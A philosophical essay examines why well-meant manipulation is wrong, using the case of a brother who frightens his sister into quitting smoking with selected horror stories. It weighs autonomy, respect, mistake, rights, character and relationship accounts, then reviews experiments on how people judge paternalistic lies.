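Buss herself has suggested one answer, in a passage from the encyclopedia's entry on autonomy that Taylor discusses. If you authorise yourself to do something because you think it will avoid a certain outcome, and it instead causes that outcome, then in a sense you never authorised what you are doing. Gerald Dworkin considers this the strongest reason for thinking that a deceived person's decision isn't her own. It fits the blood pressure patient well, since he agreed to a drug without sexual side effects and got one with them. It fits Ana much less well, because she knows that she is giving up cigarettes and that cigarettes kill people, and is mistaken only about how worried to be. Even if what she really authorises is doing whatever she has good enough reason to do, she may well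 have good enough reason to quit, in which case she has authorised quitting.

Another reply is that false beliefs and pressure make people less able to achieve the ends they have autonomously chosen, even if they can still reason and still have their own values. This explains what was wrong with the salesman's manipulation, since his herbal cure did nothing for the health Ana wanted. If Ben refused to visit until she quit, he would likewise make it harder for her to pursue an end she had chosen. But the reply can't explain what is wrong with manipulation that helps a person reach the ends she cares about most, and those are the cases the autonomy view most needs to explain.

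Martin and Strudler's own reply is better. They suggest that the deeper a factual error is, the less autonomous it makes a choice, unless the error is the person's own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Columbus knew he might be wrong, so he was gambling. If he had ignored the evidence and gone because an astrologer told him to, the error would have been his own fault. They add that when we trust someone, we leave part of our decision to them, and a person who betrays that trust takes control of it. Ana presumably assumed that her brother was telling her about the smokers he had heard of, not just ones he had selected, and she wasn't at fault for trusting him. So she has a complaint, even though he got her to do something sensible. The reply covers only manipulation that relies on trust, though, and plenty of manipulation, such as nagging, doesn't.

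Buss also argues that an autonomous person needn't reject all manipulation. Buss's main example is courtship, in which people hide their faults, feign indifference and try to make each other a little jealous. Romance might not develop very far if they stopped. If an autonomous person could welcome all this, it is hard to see why manipulation as such would violate autonomy.

Philosophers disagree about how much seduction is innocent. Tillman, in *Ethical Seduction*, argues that seduction is neither good nor bad in itself and can be ethical even when it works on someone's latent desires indirectly and without appealing to reason. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues, partly on grounds of autonomy, that some seduction is always prima facie immoral, even without force, fraud or taking advantage of desperation. Buss's argument requires only that some seduction is welcome, which is hard to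 deny.

Martin and Strudler accept that there are some. In Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing*, friends of Beatrice and Benedick stage conversations for each of them to overhear, so that each believes the other is desperately in love. Martin and Strudler think this violates nobody's autonomy. They say the same about a man whose friend invents an errand to get him to the airport, where his wife is arriving home from Iraq. In their view, deceiving a person doesn't violate his autonomy if you reasonably see yourself as acting for his sake and not as correcting some defect in him, and if the deception serves a good that he shares and that essentially depends on the deception. A surprise requires keeping something from someone, but a person can stop smoking without being tricked into it. Ben also thinks Ana's judgement needs correcting, so their principle doesn't excuse him.

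A simpler response is that manipulation isn't wrong when an autonomous person would consent to it. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan considers a similar condition, that the target must endorse the process as well as its result. She thinks some targets would, such as a gloomy friend whom you cheer up by steering the conversation towards the good things in his life. Ana, though, might be delighted to have quit and still be furious about how Ben got her to do it. If he had asked in advance whether he could frighten her with one-sided stories, she would almost certainly have said no. So one can consistently welcome a good deal of flirting and still object to what Ben did, but a defender of the view now has to explain what an autonomous person would accept, and why.

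Greenspan also thinks that manipulation can violate your autonomy even when it doesn't work. She imagines a colleague who keeps asking you to agree to important administrative matters just before you have to teach, looking agitated so that you will feel rushed. After a while you catch on and start thinking further before you answer. Greenspan thinks he still violates your autonomy, because he has put a distraction into your deliberations. You certainly have a complaint, but you saw what he was doing and made up your own mind, so it is hard to say how he has damaged your capacity or opportunity to govern yourself. Ana would also have a complaint if she had seen through Ben's stories at once and lit another cigarette.

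## The view that manipulation is wrong because it is disrespectful

If Ana sees through Ben's stories and lights another cigarette, he hasn't changed her health or her control over her life. She can still be annoyed with him, presumably because of how he was willing to treat her. On the respect view, that treatment makes manipulation wrong. Ben treated his sister as an object to be worked on, when he should have talked to her as someone who can weigh reasons.

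This view differs from the autonomy view, because the failed trick insults Ana without depriving her of anything. The two are easy to confuse. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), for example, combines them in its Kantian objection that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy.

### Persons and levers

The respect view goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. He used "humanity" to mean roughly the capacity to set ends for oneself and act on reasons. The word "merely" matters, because we use each other as means all the time. You use a taxi driver to get to the airport, but he has agreed to take you and has his own reasons for doing it. One of Kant's examples of treating someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The lender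 can't agree to what the borrower is doing, because he doesn't know the promise is false.

Philosophers have found it hard to turn this into a precise test. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, defends a reading based on actual consent. Roughly, you use someone merely as a means if you use them for your own ends without making their actual consent a condition of doing so. Ben didn't make Ana's consent a condition, and the stories would hardly have worked if he had explained how he chose them. So if he uses Ana at all, on this reading he uses her merely as a means.

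Thomas Hill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes Kant's duty of respect to include the idea that we should try to reason with people instead of manipulating them. Claudia Mills says manipulators are interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful to them as a good one if it works.

This fits Ben, even though his stories are true. The story of the man who lost his voice at forty gives her some reason not to smoke, but that isn't why Ben told it. He would have told her about a smoker who fell under a bus if he had thought it would put her off cigarettes. An honest brother would also hope to persuade her, but he would leave out a story he knew to be misleading, however well it worked.

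Unlike the harm view, the respect view can explain why Ben should have used the plain figures even if they would have frightened Ana just as much as the stories. By using the figures, he would have given her reasons to assess.

This view also explains why it matters that Ana heard the stories from Ben and not on the radio. In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, Renzo (2021) discusses a case in which Al, who dislikes Clint, gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, and she reasonably concludes that she must kill him. In a second version the evidence comes from an optical illusion, and in a third Al is honestly mistaken. Renzo accepts Sarah Buss's point that Bianca exercises her agency just as much when Al manipulates her as when he doesn't, but argues that the manipulation can still make Al, and not Bianca, the person others may harm to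 defend Clint. Similarly, Ana's decision to quit may be just as much her own whether she hears the stories from Ben or on the radio, but only Ben would be treating her disrespectfully.

### How Ben could be using Ana

The salesman who frightened Ana into buying a useless cure was obviously using her to get her money, whereas Ben only wants her to be well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism reports the Kantian complaint that denying adults their own decisions treats them as "simply means to their own good". That sounds like a contradiction, because if Ben does everything for Ana's sake, she seems to be his end.

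It sounds less contradictory once we distinguish Ana's welfare from her capacity to make decisions. Ben's end is her welfare, but Kant's principle is about her capacity to decide, and Ben may be using that capacity as a tool.

Renzo develops this thought in a 2025 paper, "Why Manipulation Is Wrong", which accepts Buss's point that manipulated people still make their own choices. If Ben had drugged Ana or hit her on the head, he would have stopped her reasoning, and nobody would call that manipulation. A manipulator needs the target to reason. In one of Renzo's earlier examples, Tom Sawyer can get his friends to paint a fence only if they decide for themselves that it is a good way to spend the afternoon.

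The manipulator then interferes with this reasoning so that the target responds badly to her reasons. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or she may do the right thing for the wrong reason, like someone who supports an anti-discrimination policy only to impress the boss. Ben's manipulation has the second effect, since Ana has good reason to quit but does so out of a fear that the facts don't justify. Ben thus uses her capacity to reason, which Kant tells us to respect, to achieve an end that he chose.

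Renzo argues that even a manipulator whose end is the target's happiness doesn't treat her as free to choose whether, and how, to pursue her own ends. "I am still imposing my end on you," Renzo writes. This is convincing when Ana wants to go on smoking, because she had considered whether cigarettes were worth the risk and Ben overruled her. Kant makes a similar point in *The Metaphysics of Morals*. He writes that, except with young children and the insane, you can't benefit people by forcing gifts on them according to your own idea of happiness, and have to go by theirs.

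The reply is less convincing when the target already has the end that the manipulator is promoting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Renzo would say that Irving still imposes an end on her, namely that she achieve the goal she is pursuing. But everyone who helps someone else has an end like that. If Ana asks Ben to help her quit smoking and he clears the ashtrays out of her flat, he wants her to achieve her goal, but he imposes nothing on her. So the wrong in Irving's case must lie in how he pursues his end, which is by tampering with Tonya's reasoning in a way that she hasn't agreed to and doesn't understand well enough to refuse.

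The alcoholic who asked his wife to use any technique she could think of, even manipulation, suggests the same thing. She manipulates his reasoning to keep him sober, but he told her to, so it would be odd to accuse her of disrespect. If he had only said that he wanted to stop drinking, he would have the same goal but could reasonably object to her tricks. So Renzo can explain why Ben wrongs Ana even when she wants to quit, but the explanation depends much more on Ben's method and her lack of consent than on whose goal he serves. (Someone like Sophie Gibert, who thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, might say that the explanation depends on Ana's rights instead.) The wrong also seems smaller when Ana wants to quit, because Ben overrules her only about how to do it.

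### Paternalism as an insult

Ben also assumes that he knows better than Ana. Several philosophers think paternalism is objectionable because of this assumption, even when the paternalist uses no tricks.

According to Seana Shiffrin, A treats B paternalistically when A substitutes her judgment for B's on a matter that is properly B's to control, because she thinks her judgment is better. Begon describes some surprising consequences of this account in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*. You can be paternalistic without restricting anyone, for example by refusing to help a friend put up shelves because you think learning carpentry would be good for her and she won't do it without a push. You can also be paternalistic by hiding a smoker's cigarettes because you distrust her willpower, even if she agrees that she should quit. Shiffrin even counts it as paternalistic to interrupt a questioner at a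 conference in order to put the question more eloquently. Few philosophers agree that this is paternalism, since the interrupter isn't trying to benefit anyone. But the example shows that it can be insulting when other people take over something that is yours to do, whether or not your welfare is at stake.

Jonathan Quong, who defines paternalism more narrowly, adds that it is no insult to think that someone lacks information through no fault of her own. So Ben could have told Ana something new about cigarettes without insulting her. But she already knew the risks. His tactics suggest that he thinks she weighs them badly or can't act on her own conclusions.

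In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) distinguishes three powers that a paternalist can distrust. Recognition is the power to see that an option is worth considering, discrimination is the power to choose among the options, and satisfaction is the power to carry out the choice. On Cholbi's view, interfering with a power is worse the more central it is to a person's identity, meaning her understanding of what she values and why. Satisfaction is the least central because, according to a London School of Economics blog post on this view, anyone who shares her goal has reason to pursue it efficiently, so her choice of means isn't closely tied to who she is.

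If Ana has resolved to quit and Ben hides her lighter, he interferes only with satisfaction. His horror stories interfere with discrimination, because they distort how she compares smoking with quitting. On this account, it would be worse still if he arranged things so that smoking never occurred to her as an option.

This explains why Ben does less wrong when Ana already wants to quit. But interfering with recognition is probably not always the worst kind of interference. If your friend is a recovering gambler, not mentioning that a casino has opened nearby seems kinder than frightening him with stories of ruined families. In one of Cholbi's own examples, someone disables the pop-up advertisements that feed another person's compulsive spending. Cholbi considers this more objectionable than encouraging her to be frugal by insisting that she not buy you birthday presents, but plenty of compulsive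 spenders would be grateful for the help with the advertisements.

Another difficulty is that the paternalist may be right. Begon reports the objection that we all reason badly some of the time, so it needn't be insulting to think that somebody is doing so now. Cholbi replies that we owe people deference even when they don't reason with full competence. Begon considers the related idea that a person's autonomy gives us an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. On this view, even if Ben is right that Ana is being foolish, he shouldn't treat her foolishness as grounds for taking over her decision. Similarly, a football captain can't award himself a penalty, even if he is right that the referee missed a foul.

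### Whether the disrespect lies in the method or the motive

Distrust can't explain what is wrong with manipulation in general, because the salesman manipulates Ana without being paternalistic. Paternalism doesn't always involve manipulation either, as the friend who won't help with the shelves shows. Cholbi treats manipulation as a separate kind of wrong that many paternalistic acts also involve, so Ben may be wronging Ana in two ways.

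Shiffrin thinks that reasoning with someone shows proper respect for her agency, but George Tsai argued in 2014 that even giving people reasons can be paternalistic. Suppose Ana has set aside Sunday to think about smoking. On Saturday Ben brings her a folder of mortality tables because he doesn't trust her to find or weigh the evidence herself. Although the tables are accurate and fairly chosen, he has pre-empted the thinking she meant to do, and she could reasonably find this patronising.

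But he hasn't manipulated her, because she can see exactly what he is doing and tell him to leave. Now suppose Ben thinks Ana has excellent judgment and would quit if she saw the figures, but he can't be bothered to look them up, so he frightens her with horror stories that he knows are misleading. She has a legitimate complaint even though he trusts her judgment, so at least some of the disrespect must lie in the method.

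Distrust can add to the disrespect. In a later chapter, *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai separates two things that people object to in paternalism, the distrustful attitude and the attempt to take over someone's decision. Tsai thinks the attitude matters more between individuals than between governments and citizens. An official saying that Americans need to save more money is different from your in-laws saying that you do. If so, Ben's stories are more insulting than the official warning that a tiny risk of heart disease would "triple", although both exaggerate a danger.

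But Tsai also thinks a close relationship can make paternalism less objectionable. A friend who hides your cigarettes may do nothing wrong where a stranger would, partly because you and your friend share a history and trust each other. This is plausible as a defense of the distrust, since a brother's worries may rest on years of knowing you. It is less plausible as a defense of Ben's method, because Ana's trust in him is part of why she didn't suspect that he had selected the stories.

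### Kant on lying out of kindness

Kant discusses well-meant deception in a 1797 essay, "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy". In his example, a murderer asks you whether the friend he is hunting is in your house. Kant notoriously says you mustn't lie even then.

The essay is less relevant to Ben than its title suggests. The lie would protect your friend, not the murderer you told it to, so you wouldn't be manipulating someone for their own good. Kant argues that you would wrong humanity in general, because lies undermine the trust on which contracts and other rights depend. He doesn't argue that you would wrong the murderer, who has no right to demand an answer. His argument doesn't give Ana a complaint of her own, for much the same reason that the rule against manipulation didn't. It is also about lies, and Ben's stories were true.

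You can also reject Kant's verdict on the murderer and still object to what Ben did. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone might think that lies and force are sometimes permissible when they prevent harm to others, but always wrong when they prevent people from harming themselves. This position is coherent because Ana gets to decide whether she smokes, but your friend's death isn't up to the murderer. It is still extreme, and most people who take the respect view need only say that what Ben did was pro tanto wrong.

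### Cold reasoning and self-ruin

A common worry about Kantian views is that they make respect too intellectual. If respecting people means treating them as reasoners, perhaps we should influence them only by what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "coldly intellectual" persuasion. That would rule out many ordinary, decent ways of influencing people. For example, asking a child how she would feel if somebody took her toys appeals to her feelings, but it doesn't treat her as a thing.

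The respect view can allow appeals to emotion, because people can have good reasons for their emotions. On Renzo's account, manipulators interfere with how people respond to their reasons for beliefs and attitudes, and attitudes include emotions. Some fear is a good response to the risks of smoking. Ben could have told Ana, in tears, that he was terrified of having to bury her. If that was true, his fear would have been a relevant fact, and tears would have been a fitting way to express it. But he shouldn't have made her more afraid than he thought the facts supported.

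This reply works less well for kind influences that give people no reasons. If you choose soft lighting and slow music to relax a shy guest, you are using levers in much the way Mills describes, but hardly anyone would find it disrespectful. The best answer is probably that the guest would gladly agree to it, which again relies heavily on consent.

Other critics think that respect sometimes requires us to interfere. Begon describes the objection that it seems contradictory to respect people's capacity for autonomy so much that we let them destroy it. If that capacity is valuable, we seem to have reason to stop people from selling themselves into slavery or choosing a lobotomy, even if they do so voluntarily. Smoking also endangers that capacity, because it risks a much earlier death. Some philosophers add that people have duties to themselves, and may not throw their lives away for frivolous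 reasons.

But this objection treats autonomy as something to promote, whereas respecting autonomy is closer to honouring it. If you respect a judge's authority, you accept her rulings, even some you think are mistaken, and you don't rig the evidence to help her decide better. The objection is more persuasive about lobotomy than about smoking, because a lobotomy could immediately destroy a person's ability to decide, whereas Ana may go on running her own life for decades.

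Even if respect required Ben to stop Ana from smoking, it wouldn't follow that he should manipulate her. He could throw her cigarettes in the bin in front of her, which would be high-handed, but she could argue with him about it. If only the frightening stories would work, a defender of the respect view could follow Cholbi and weigh how much Ana gains against how Ben interferes with her rational powers. A great enough benefit might then justify frightening her, though it would still be disrespectful.

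## Views that locate the wrong in mistakes, rights, character or relationships

Ben's stories make Ana more afraid of cigarettes than the evidence warrants, which is a mistake. In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle argues that manipulation is influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake, and that it is bad because mistakes are bad.

Noggle's 1996 definition covered faulty beliefs, desires and emotions, so it had trouble explaining manipulation by pressure. The new account adds weakness of will, which means acting against your own judgment of what is best. If a teenager nags for a phone until his parents give in, and they still think it's a bad idea, they have made this kind of mistake. On this account, trickery and pressure are both ways of getting someone to make a mistake.

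This works only if people who give in to pressure act against their better judgment, and Cohen doubts that they do. Suppose Ben refuses to visit until Ana quits smoking, and she decides that seeing her brother matters more to her than cigarettes. She has weighed a real loss and responded sensibly. It is hard to find a mistake in her reasoning, but Ben still seems to have manipulated her.

### Lucky mistakes

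The horror stories do cause Ana to make a mistake, but she is healthier for it. Whether Noggle can still object depends on why mistakes are bad.

Perhaps mistakes are bad because they usually stop us from getting what we want. A wrong turning usually makes you late, but if it happens to be a short cut, you have nothing to regret. If mistakes are bad only for this reason, Ben has done nothing bad, and Noggle's view gives the same verdict as the harm view in benevolent cases.

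Noggle would do better to say that mistakes are bad in themselves. A faulty proof is still faulty when it reaches the right answer. Likewise, Ana's fear is a flaw in her thinking even if things turn out well. According to the publisher's description of the book, Noggle holds that the worst manipulation also has bad effects on well-being and autonomy. On that view, Ben's stories could be bad but much less bad than the salesman's.

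Cohen questions whether mistakes have the right sort of badness to explain what is wrong with manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related worry that people often experience manipulation as a violation. If Ana found out what Ben had done, she would hardly complain that she had overestimated a probability. She might have made the same mistake after listening to the radio, and she wouldn't feel violated by that.

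Noggle could reply that causing something bad on purpose is worse than letting it happen, which does distinguish Ben from the radio. For example, it is worse if your brother deliberately gives you a cold than if you just catch one. But the deliberate cold is worse mainly because of what it shows about your brother's attitude to you, and the respect view already explains that.

### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

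Moti Gorin's 2018 paper "Paternalistic Manipulation" looks at the gap between what a manipulated person does and why she does it. Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The target may be reasoning perfectly well. In benevolent cases she even does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

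Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits have written about a similar gap in ethics. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who gives honest change because cheating would drive customers away. He gets no moral credit for doing the right thing, because his reason has nothing to do with why honesty is right. For Markovits, an action has moral worth to the extent that you do it for the reasons that make it right, even if you don't realise that they make it right. Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. If he helps because Jim is a person, he deserves credit anyway.

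Something similar applies to prudence. Ana has good reason to quit smoking, but she is moved by the man who lost his voice at forty, and this makes her decision fragile. Just as the shopkeeper may start cheating once he can get away with it, Ana may start smoking again when she meets a cheerful ninety-year-old who smokes a packet a day.

However, Gorin's description fits Ana only if quitting is what she has most reason to do. The encyclopedia points out that there are many notions of reason, and that people who define manipulation this way have to choose among them. If Ana's reasons depend on her own considered values, and she thought the pleasure was worth the risk, Ben may have got her to do the wrong thing for the wrong reason.

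It also isn't obvious that you wrong people by getting them to act in ways that have no moral worth. A council that fines people for dropping litter makes many of them tidy only to avoid the fine, which earns them no moral credit, but it doesn't wrong them. Gorin could answer that a fine gives people a real reason to be tidy, whereas Ben only changes how Ana's existing reasons strike her. On this answer, the problem is that Ben didn't offer her a reason, and the poor quality of her motive is a result of that.

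### Which right Ben infringes

In the opening of a 2023 paper, reprinted in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), Sophie Gibert proposes that we explain the wrong in manipulation by our rights against other people's interference. On this reductive view, manipulation is wrong only when and because it infringes some right other than a right not to be manipulated. Gibert thinks it is a mistake to look for the wrong in what happens to the target's reasoning.

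Gibert's argument relies on cases, several of which appear in Parmer's *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024). A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the sweaters look cheap afterwards. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing safe, so that he takes bad risks. A negotiator plays on her counterpart's ego. They all make someone reason worse, and Gibert thinks that none of them does anything wrong, even pro tanto. But it would be wrong for the negotiator to bring up sensitive facts about her counterpart's past so that he is too ashamed to bargain well. Both tactics impair his reasoning, so something else must make the second one wrong, for instance that it violates his right to privacy.

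Parmer doubts that the cases are so innocent. Referees can penalise rugby players who fake an injury, and American judges can exclude evidence that is likely to mislead a jury. Even where such tactics are fine, they may be fine because of a convention. Boxers are allowed to knock each other out, but it doesn't follow that knocking people out is normally fine. Gibert also argues that a negotiator who tricks a hostage taker into surrendering owes him no apology. Parmer replies that the police don't owe him an apology for locking him up either, even though locking people up is wrong without a special justification.

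If Parmer is right about conventions, we can learn little about Ben from Gibert's cases. Ana wasn't competing with her brother when he told her about the man who lost his voice, and she hadn't agreed to anything like the rules of boxing.

Gibert could still condemn Ben for infringing a right, most obviously the right not to be misled. In another case Parmer discusses, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that he has no chance with her. Gibert suggests that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Ben also misleads someone with carefully chosen truths, so perhaps he violates the same right.

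Parmer thinks it is ad hoc to bring in this right without a general theory of which rights against interference we have. The theory would also have to forbid misleading people while allowing us to manipulate them, which sounds difficult.

Ana already knows how dangerous smoking is, and Ben misleads her mainly about how he picked the stories. If he had admitted that they were the worst he could find, and they had haunted her anyway, he would no longer be misleading her, but he would still be using a fear that he thinks is excessive. If that wrongs her, Gibert must appeal to another right. A right to decide for herself whether to smoke doesn't obviously help, because she still decides. A right against interference with her mind would cover the case, but a right that broad is hard to tell apart from a right not to be manipulated.

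Gibert could instead accept that the candid Ben does nothing wrong. That isn't absurd, since Ana knows what he is up to and can tell him to stop. It is harder to accept Gibert's claim that, in the original case, Ana's only complaint is that Ben misled her. Parmer points out that people complain about manipulation as such all the time, and that Gibert needs to explain why they keep getting their own complaint wrong. If Massimo Renzo, another critic of the reductive view, is right that manipulators exploit their targets' power to respond to reasons, then targets can complain about that, and we don't need to find a separate right.

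### Ben's character

Marcia Baron focuses on the manipulator's character. Aristotle thought each virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in trying to influence other people. At the other extreme is someone who lets a drunk guest drive home because he doesn't like to interfere. Ben might also have failed Ana as a brother if he had never mentioned cigarettes because he thought it was none of his business.

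On this view, it matters what Ben tried before he told Ana horror stories. Baron says manipulative people resort too quickly to tricks, complaints and threats. Baron also mentions, in a passage Cohen quotes, "an impatience over the nuisance of having to treat them as rational". Ben would show less of this vice if he had argued honestly with Ana for years before turning to horror stories than if he had started with them because he found arguing tedious.

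On Baron's view, good intentions probably don't clear a manipulator of wrongdoing. Baron writes that even the most benevolent manipulation usually reflects a failure to see others as rational beings, or impatience at having to treat them that way. But Cázares-Blanco (2025), in *El valor de la manipulación en las relaciones de confianza*, suggests that Baron wouldn't call it manipulation when a friend keeps you from relapsing into a bad habit by reminding you how ashamed you were last time.

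Baron's account could also explain why the terrified brother is manipulative when he passes on only horror stories because he sincerely thinks nothing else is relevant. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, he isn't. For Baron, someone can manipulate by aiming to get another person to do what he wants while being reckless about the means, even if he is unaware that he has this aim.

But people can go too far in influencing others without manipulating them. In the encyclopedia's example, someone keeps offering you good arguments after you have made it clear that you don't want them. He is trying too hard to influence you, but he isn't manipulating you. And if Ben is usually patient and honest, losing his nerve once and telling his sister some lurid stories doesn't make him a manipulative person, though Ana could still complain about that evening. Baron's view seems more useful for deciding how harshly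 to judge Ben than for explaining Ana's complaint against him.

### What Ana trusts Ben to do

Patricia Greenspan thinks that when manipulation is wrong, it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved, which vary from one relationship to another. For example, she thinks friends normally have the authority to take care of each other, and someone who cheers up a gloomy friend is using that authority.

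Cázares-Blanco develops this idea by looking at trust. When you trust someone to look after something, you leave some decisions to their judgment. If your niece feeds your cat while you are away and the cat gets hurt, she should take it to the vet, even though you only mentioned food, but she shouldn't have it neutered while she is there. Trust can leave room for manipulation in the same way. A brother who knows you are afraid of flying might distract you by getting you to talk about a subject that fascinates you and bores him, and you would probably be grateful. But if your doctor exaggerates how ill you are to get you to try an experimental treatment, she abuses your trust, because you rely on her for honest information.

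Ben is Ana's brother, but his tactics are more like the doctor's. Ana may well trust him to comfort her and to tell her when he is worried, but she is much less likely to have let him decide whether she smokes. His stories are therefore closer to neutering the cat than to taking it to the vet.

I find this more illuminating than the appeal to character, but relationships can have bad terms. In a family whose members routinely frighten each other into compliance, Ben wouldn't be breaking any rules, yet Ana might have more to complain about. A stranger on a train could tell her the same stories for the same reason. Greenspan would have to say either that the stranger does nothing wrong or that we owe certain terms to everyone, which presumably include something like respect.

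### Whether manipulation needs a justification

Cázares-Blanco agrees with Cohen that there is nothing wrong with manipulation as such. In Cohen's view, to call an influence manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a machine. How apt this is depends on factors such as how far the influence exploits psychological weaknesses and how well hidden it is. Cohen thinks manipulation seems bad because we think of the extreme cases.

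Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, rejects the claim that manipulation always shows disrespect. A mild case makes this plausible. You are late to meet a colleague who easily feels slighted, because your daughter wouldn't get dressed. You text the colleague a slightly more dramatic version of what happened because you care how she feels.

Ben also acts out of concern, but his stories are much closer to the extreme cases. They exploit Ana's fear, depend on something he hides from her, and change a decision she had thought about. So you can accept everything Cohen says about the text message and still think Ben wronged his sister.

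Cázares-Blanco goes further and argues that people sometimes have good reason to seek out manipulation by someone they trust. A woman goes on a feminist march because her friend keeps insisting, is moved by the chanting, and only later studies the arguments. A student catches a professor's enthusiasm for an author whose importance he can't yet see. Both gain something they might never have gained from arguments alone. But Cázares-Blanco counts almost any influence besides coercion and rational persuasion as manipulation. If the professor's enthusiasm is sincere, it needn't involve trickery or pressure, and many philosophers wouldn't call it manipulation.

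Even this generous view doesn't excuse Ben. Cázares-Blanco condemns a mother who tells her daughter that it is selfish not to have a child and that her husband will leave her. The objection is that the mother is interfering with a decision that only her daughter should make, not that she fails to give rational arguments. Smoking is Ana's decision too. But if that were the whole objection, it would count just as much against Ben if he showed her the mortality figures and tried to talk her out of smoking. Most people think a brother may do that, so his method must make some difference.

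## How people judge manipulation and lies that benefit them

Most people would probably let Ben show Ana the mortality figures but object to his horror stories. Psychologists have run experiments that help to check this guess, but the closest ones are mostly about lies, which are easier to stage than one-sided storytelling.

### Lies that clearly help

Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical?*, had people judge a player, called the Sender, in a game played for small sums of money. The Sender sees a number and reports it, truthfully or not, to a Receiver, who then has to pick a number. If the Receiver picks correctly, the Sender gets $2 and the Receiver gets nothing. If the Receiver picks wrongly, the Sender gets $1.75 and the Receiver gets $1. Receivers don't know the payoffs and usually pick the number the Sender reports, so a Sender who lies gives up 25 cents to get someone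 else a dollar. On a seven-point scale of moral character, these liars scored 5.03 on average, and Senders who told the truth scored 4.30.

The honest Sender was also the selfish one, so this result doesn't show that people saw nothing wrong with the lie. In a second experiment the researchers varied honesty and motive separately. Generous Senders scored 5.21 and selfish ones 3.71, while honest Senders scored 4.98 and liars 3.97. Lying lowered a Sender's score by about as much whether the motive was generous or selfish. People apparently held the lie against the generous liar but thought the generosity mattered more, as you would expect if they regard lying as pro tanto wrong but sometimes right on balance.

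A third experiment comes close to asking whether it would have been better if the plain figures had worked instead. In some versions of the game, the Receiver got the same amount whether the Sender lied or not. Liars then scored 3.62 and truth-tellers 4.64. If people objected to lies only when they left the Receiver worse off, the two should have scored the same. (A pointless lie is an odd thing to tell, however, and some participants may have suspected a nasty motive.)

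In the second experiment, a computer sometimes replaced the Sender's message with the opposite one, so that a kind lie failed to help. This made no difference to the ratings. People who judge by harm seem to judge by the harm or benefit the Sender intended, not by what happened.

### Lies that assume what is good for you

Everyone prefers a dollar to nothing, but Ben can't be nearly as sure that Ana would prefer a longer life to cigarettes, especially since she has told him otherwise. *Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) reports seven studies of this riskier kind of lie, with 2,260 participants. It calls a lie paternalistic if the liar intends to benefit the target but has to assume what is good for her, and contrasts this with a lie that both people know to be in the target's interest.

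In the first three studies, each participant played the Receiver in a coin-flip game. A Sender, who was in fact simulated by a computer, reported heads or tails, and the participant then chose a side. A correct choice led to one prize and a wrong choice to another. Only the Sender knew the prizes, and the Sender had no financial stake in the choice. Afterwards, participants learned how the coin had landed and what the prizes were, so they could see whether the Sender had lied and which prize the lie had led them to.

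For the paternalistic lies, the researchers picked pairs of prizes that people like about equally. For the other lies, one prize was simply better, namely two lottery tickets instead of one. Lupoli (2018), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*, a dissertation that reprints the paper, gives these average ratings of the Sender's moral character for the paternalistic version:

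| Prizes (as lottery entries) | Honest Sender | Lying Sender | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $1, or 25% chance of $2.25 | 4.94 | 3.62 | 1.20 |
| $25 gift card for McDonald's, or for Whole Foods | 5.26 | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| $10 today, or $30 in three months | 5.40 | 3.67 | 1.40 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large, so these are very large effects. When the lie got people a second lottery ticket, liars were no longer rated lower than honest Senders. They scored a little higher in the first study (4.54 against 3.99, a borderline result), and there was no significant difference in the third.

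People like the two prizes about equally, so a lying Sender does the average Receiver no more harm than an honest one. Participants still thought much worse of the liar, which is a problem for the idea that the harm view captures common sense.

An individual participant might have lost out by getting the prize she liked less, so in the fourth study the researchers first asked 223 people whether they would rather have $10 immediately or $30 in three months. Getting the preferred prize made people considerably more satisfied (5.70 against 4.33). A lie reduced satisfaction from 5.49 to 4.65 on average, and the drop was about the same whether or not people got the prize they wanted.

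Explaining a lie afterwards doesn't help much either. In the fifth study, participants could take away up to $10 from a bonus the Sender might win. They took $1.97 on average from liars and $1.23 from honest Senders. Some Senders added a note that read "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want". Participants thought somewhat better of liars who sent the note, but punished them just as much.

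### Why people object

Lupoli and colleagues asked participants three more questions to help explain the low ratings. Those who had received a paternalistic lie were more likely to doubt that the Sender was trying to do what was best for them, and to think that the Sender had violated their autonomy and guessed their preferences wrongly. Each of these beliefs statistically accounted for part of the difference in moral ratings.

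The second result may offer the autonomy view some support, but doubts about the Sender's motives explained more of the difference than autonomy did. In the third study, Lupoli reports, those doubts accounted for between 0.62 and 1.06 points, compared with 0.10 to 0.28 for autonomy and 0.05 to 0.21 for wrongly guessed preferences. Perhaps people who condemn a kind liar often don't believe that he is kind. If so, they are judging a different person from the one in the example, which would weaken the case against the harm view.

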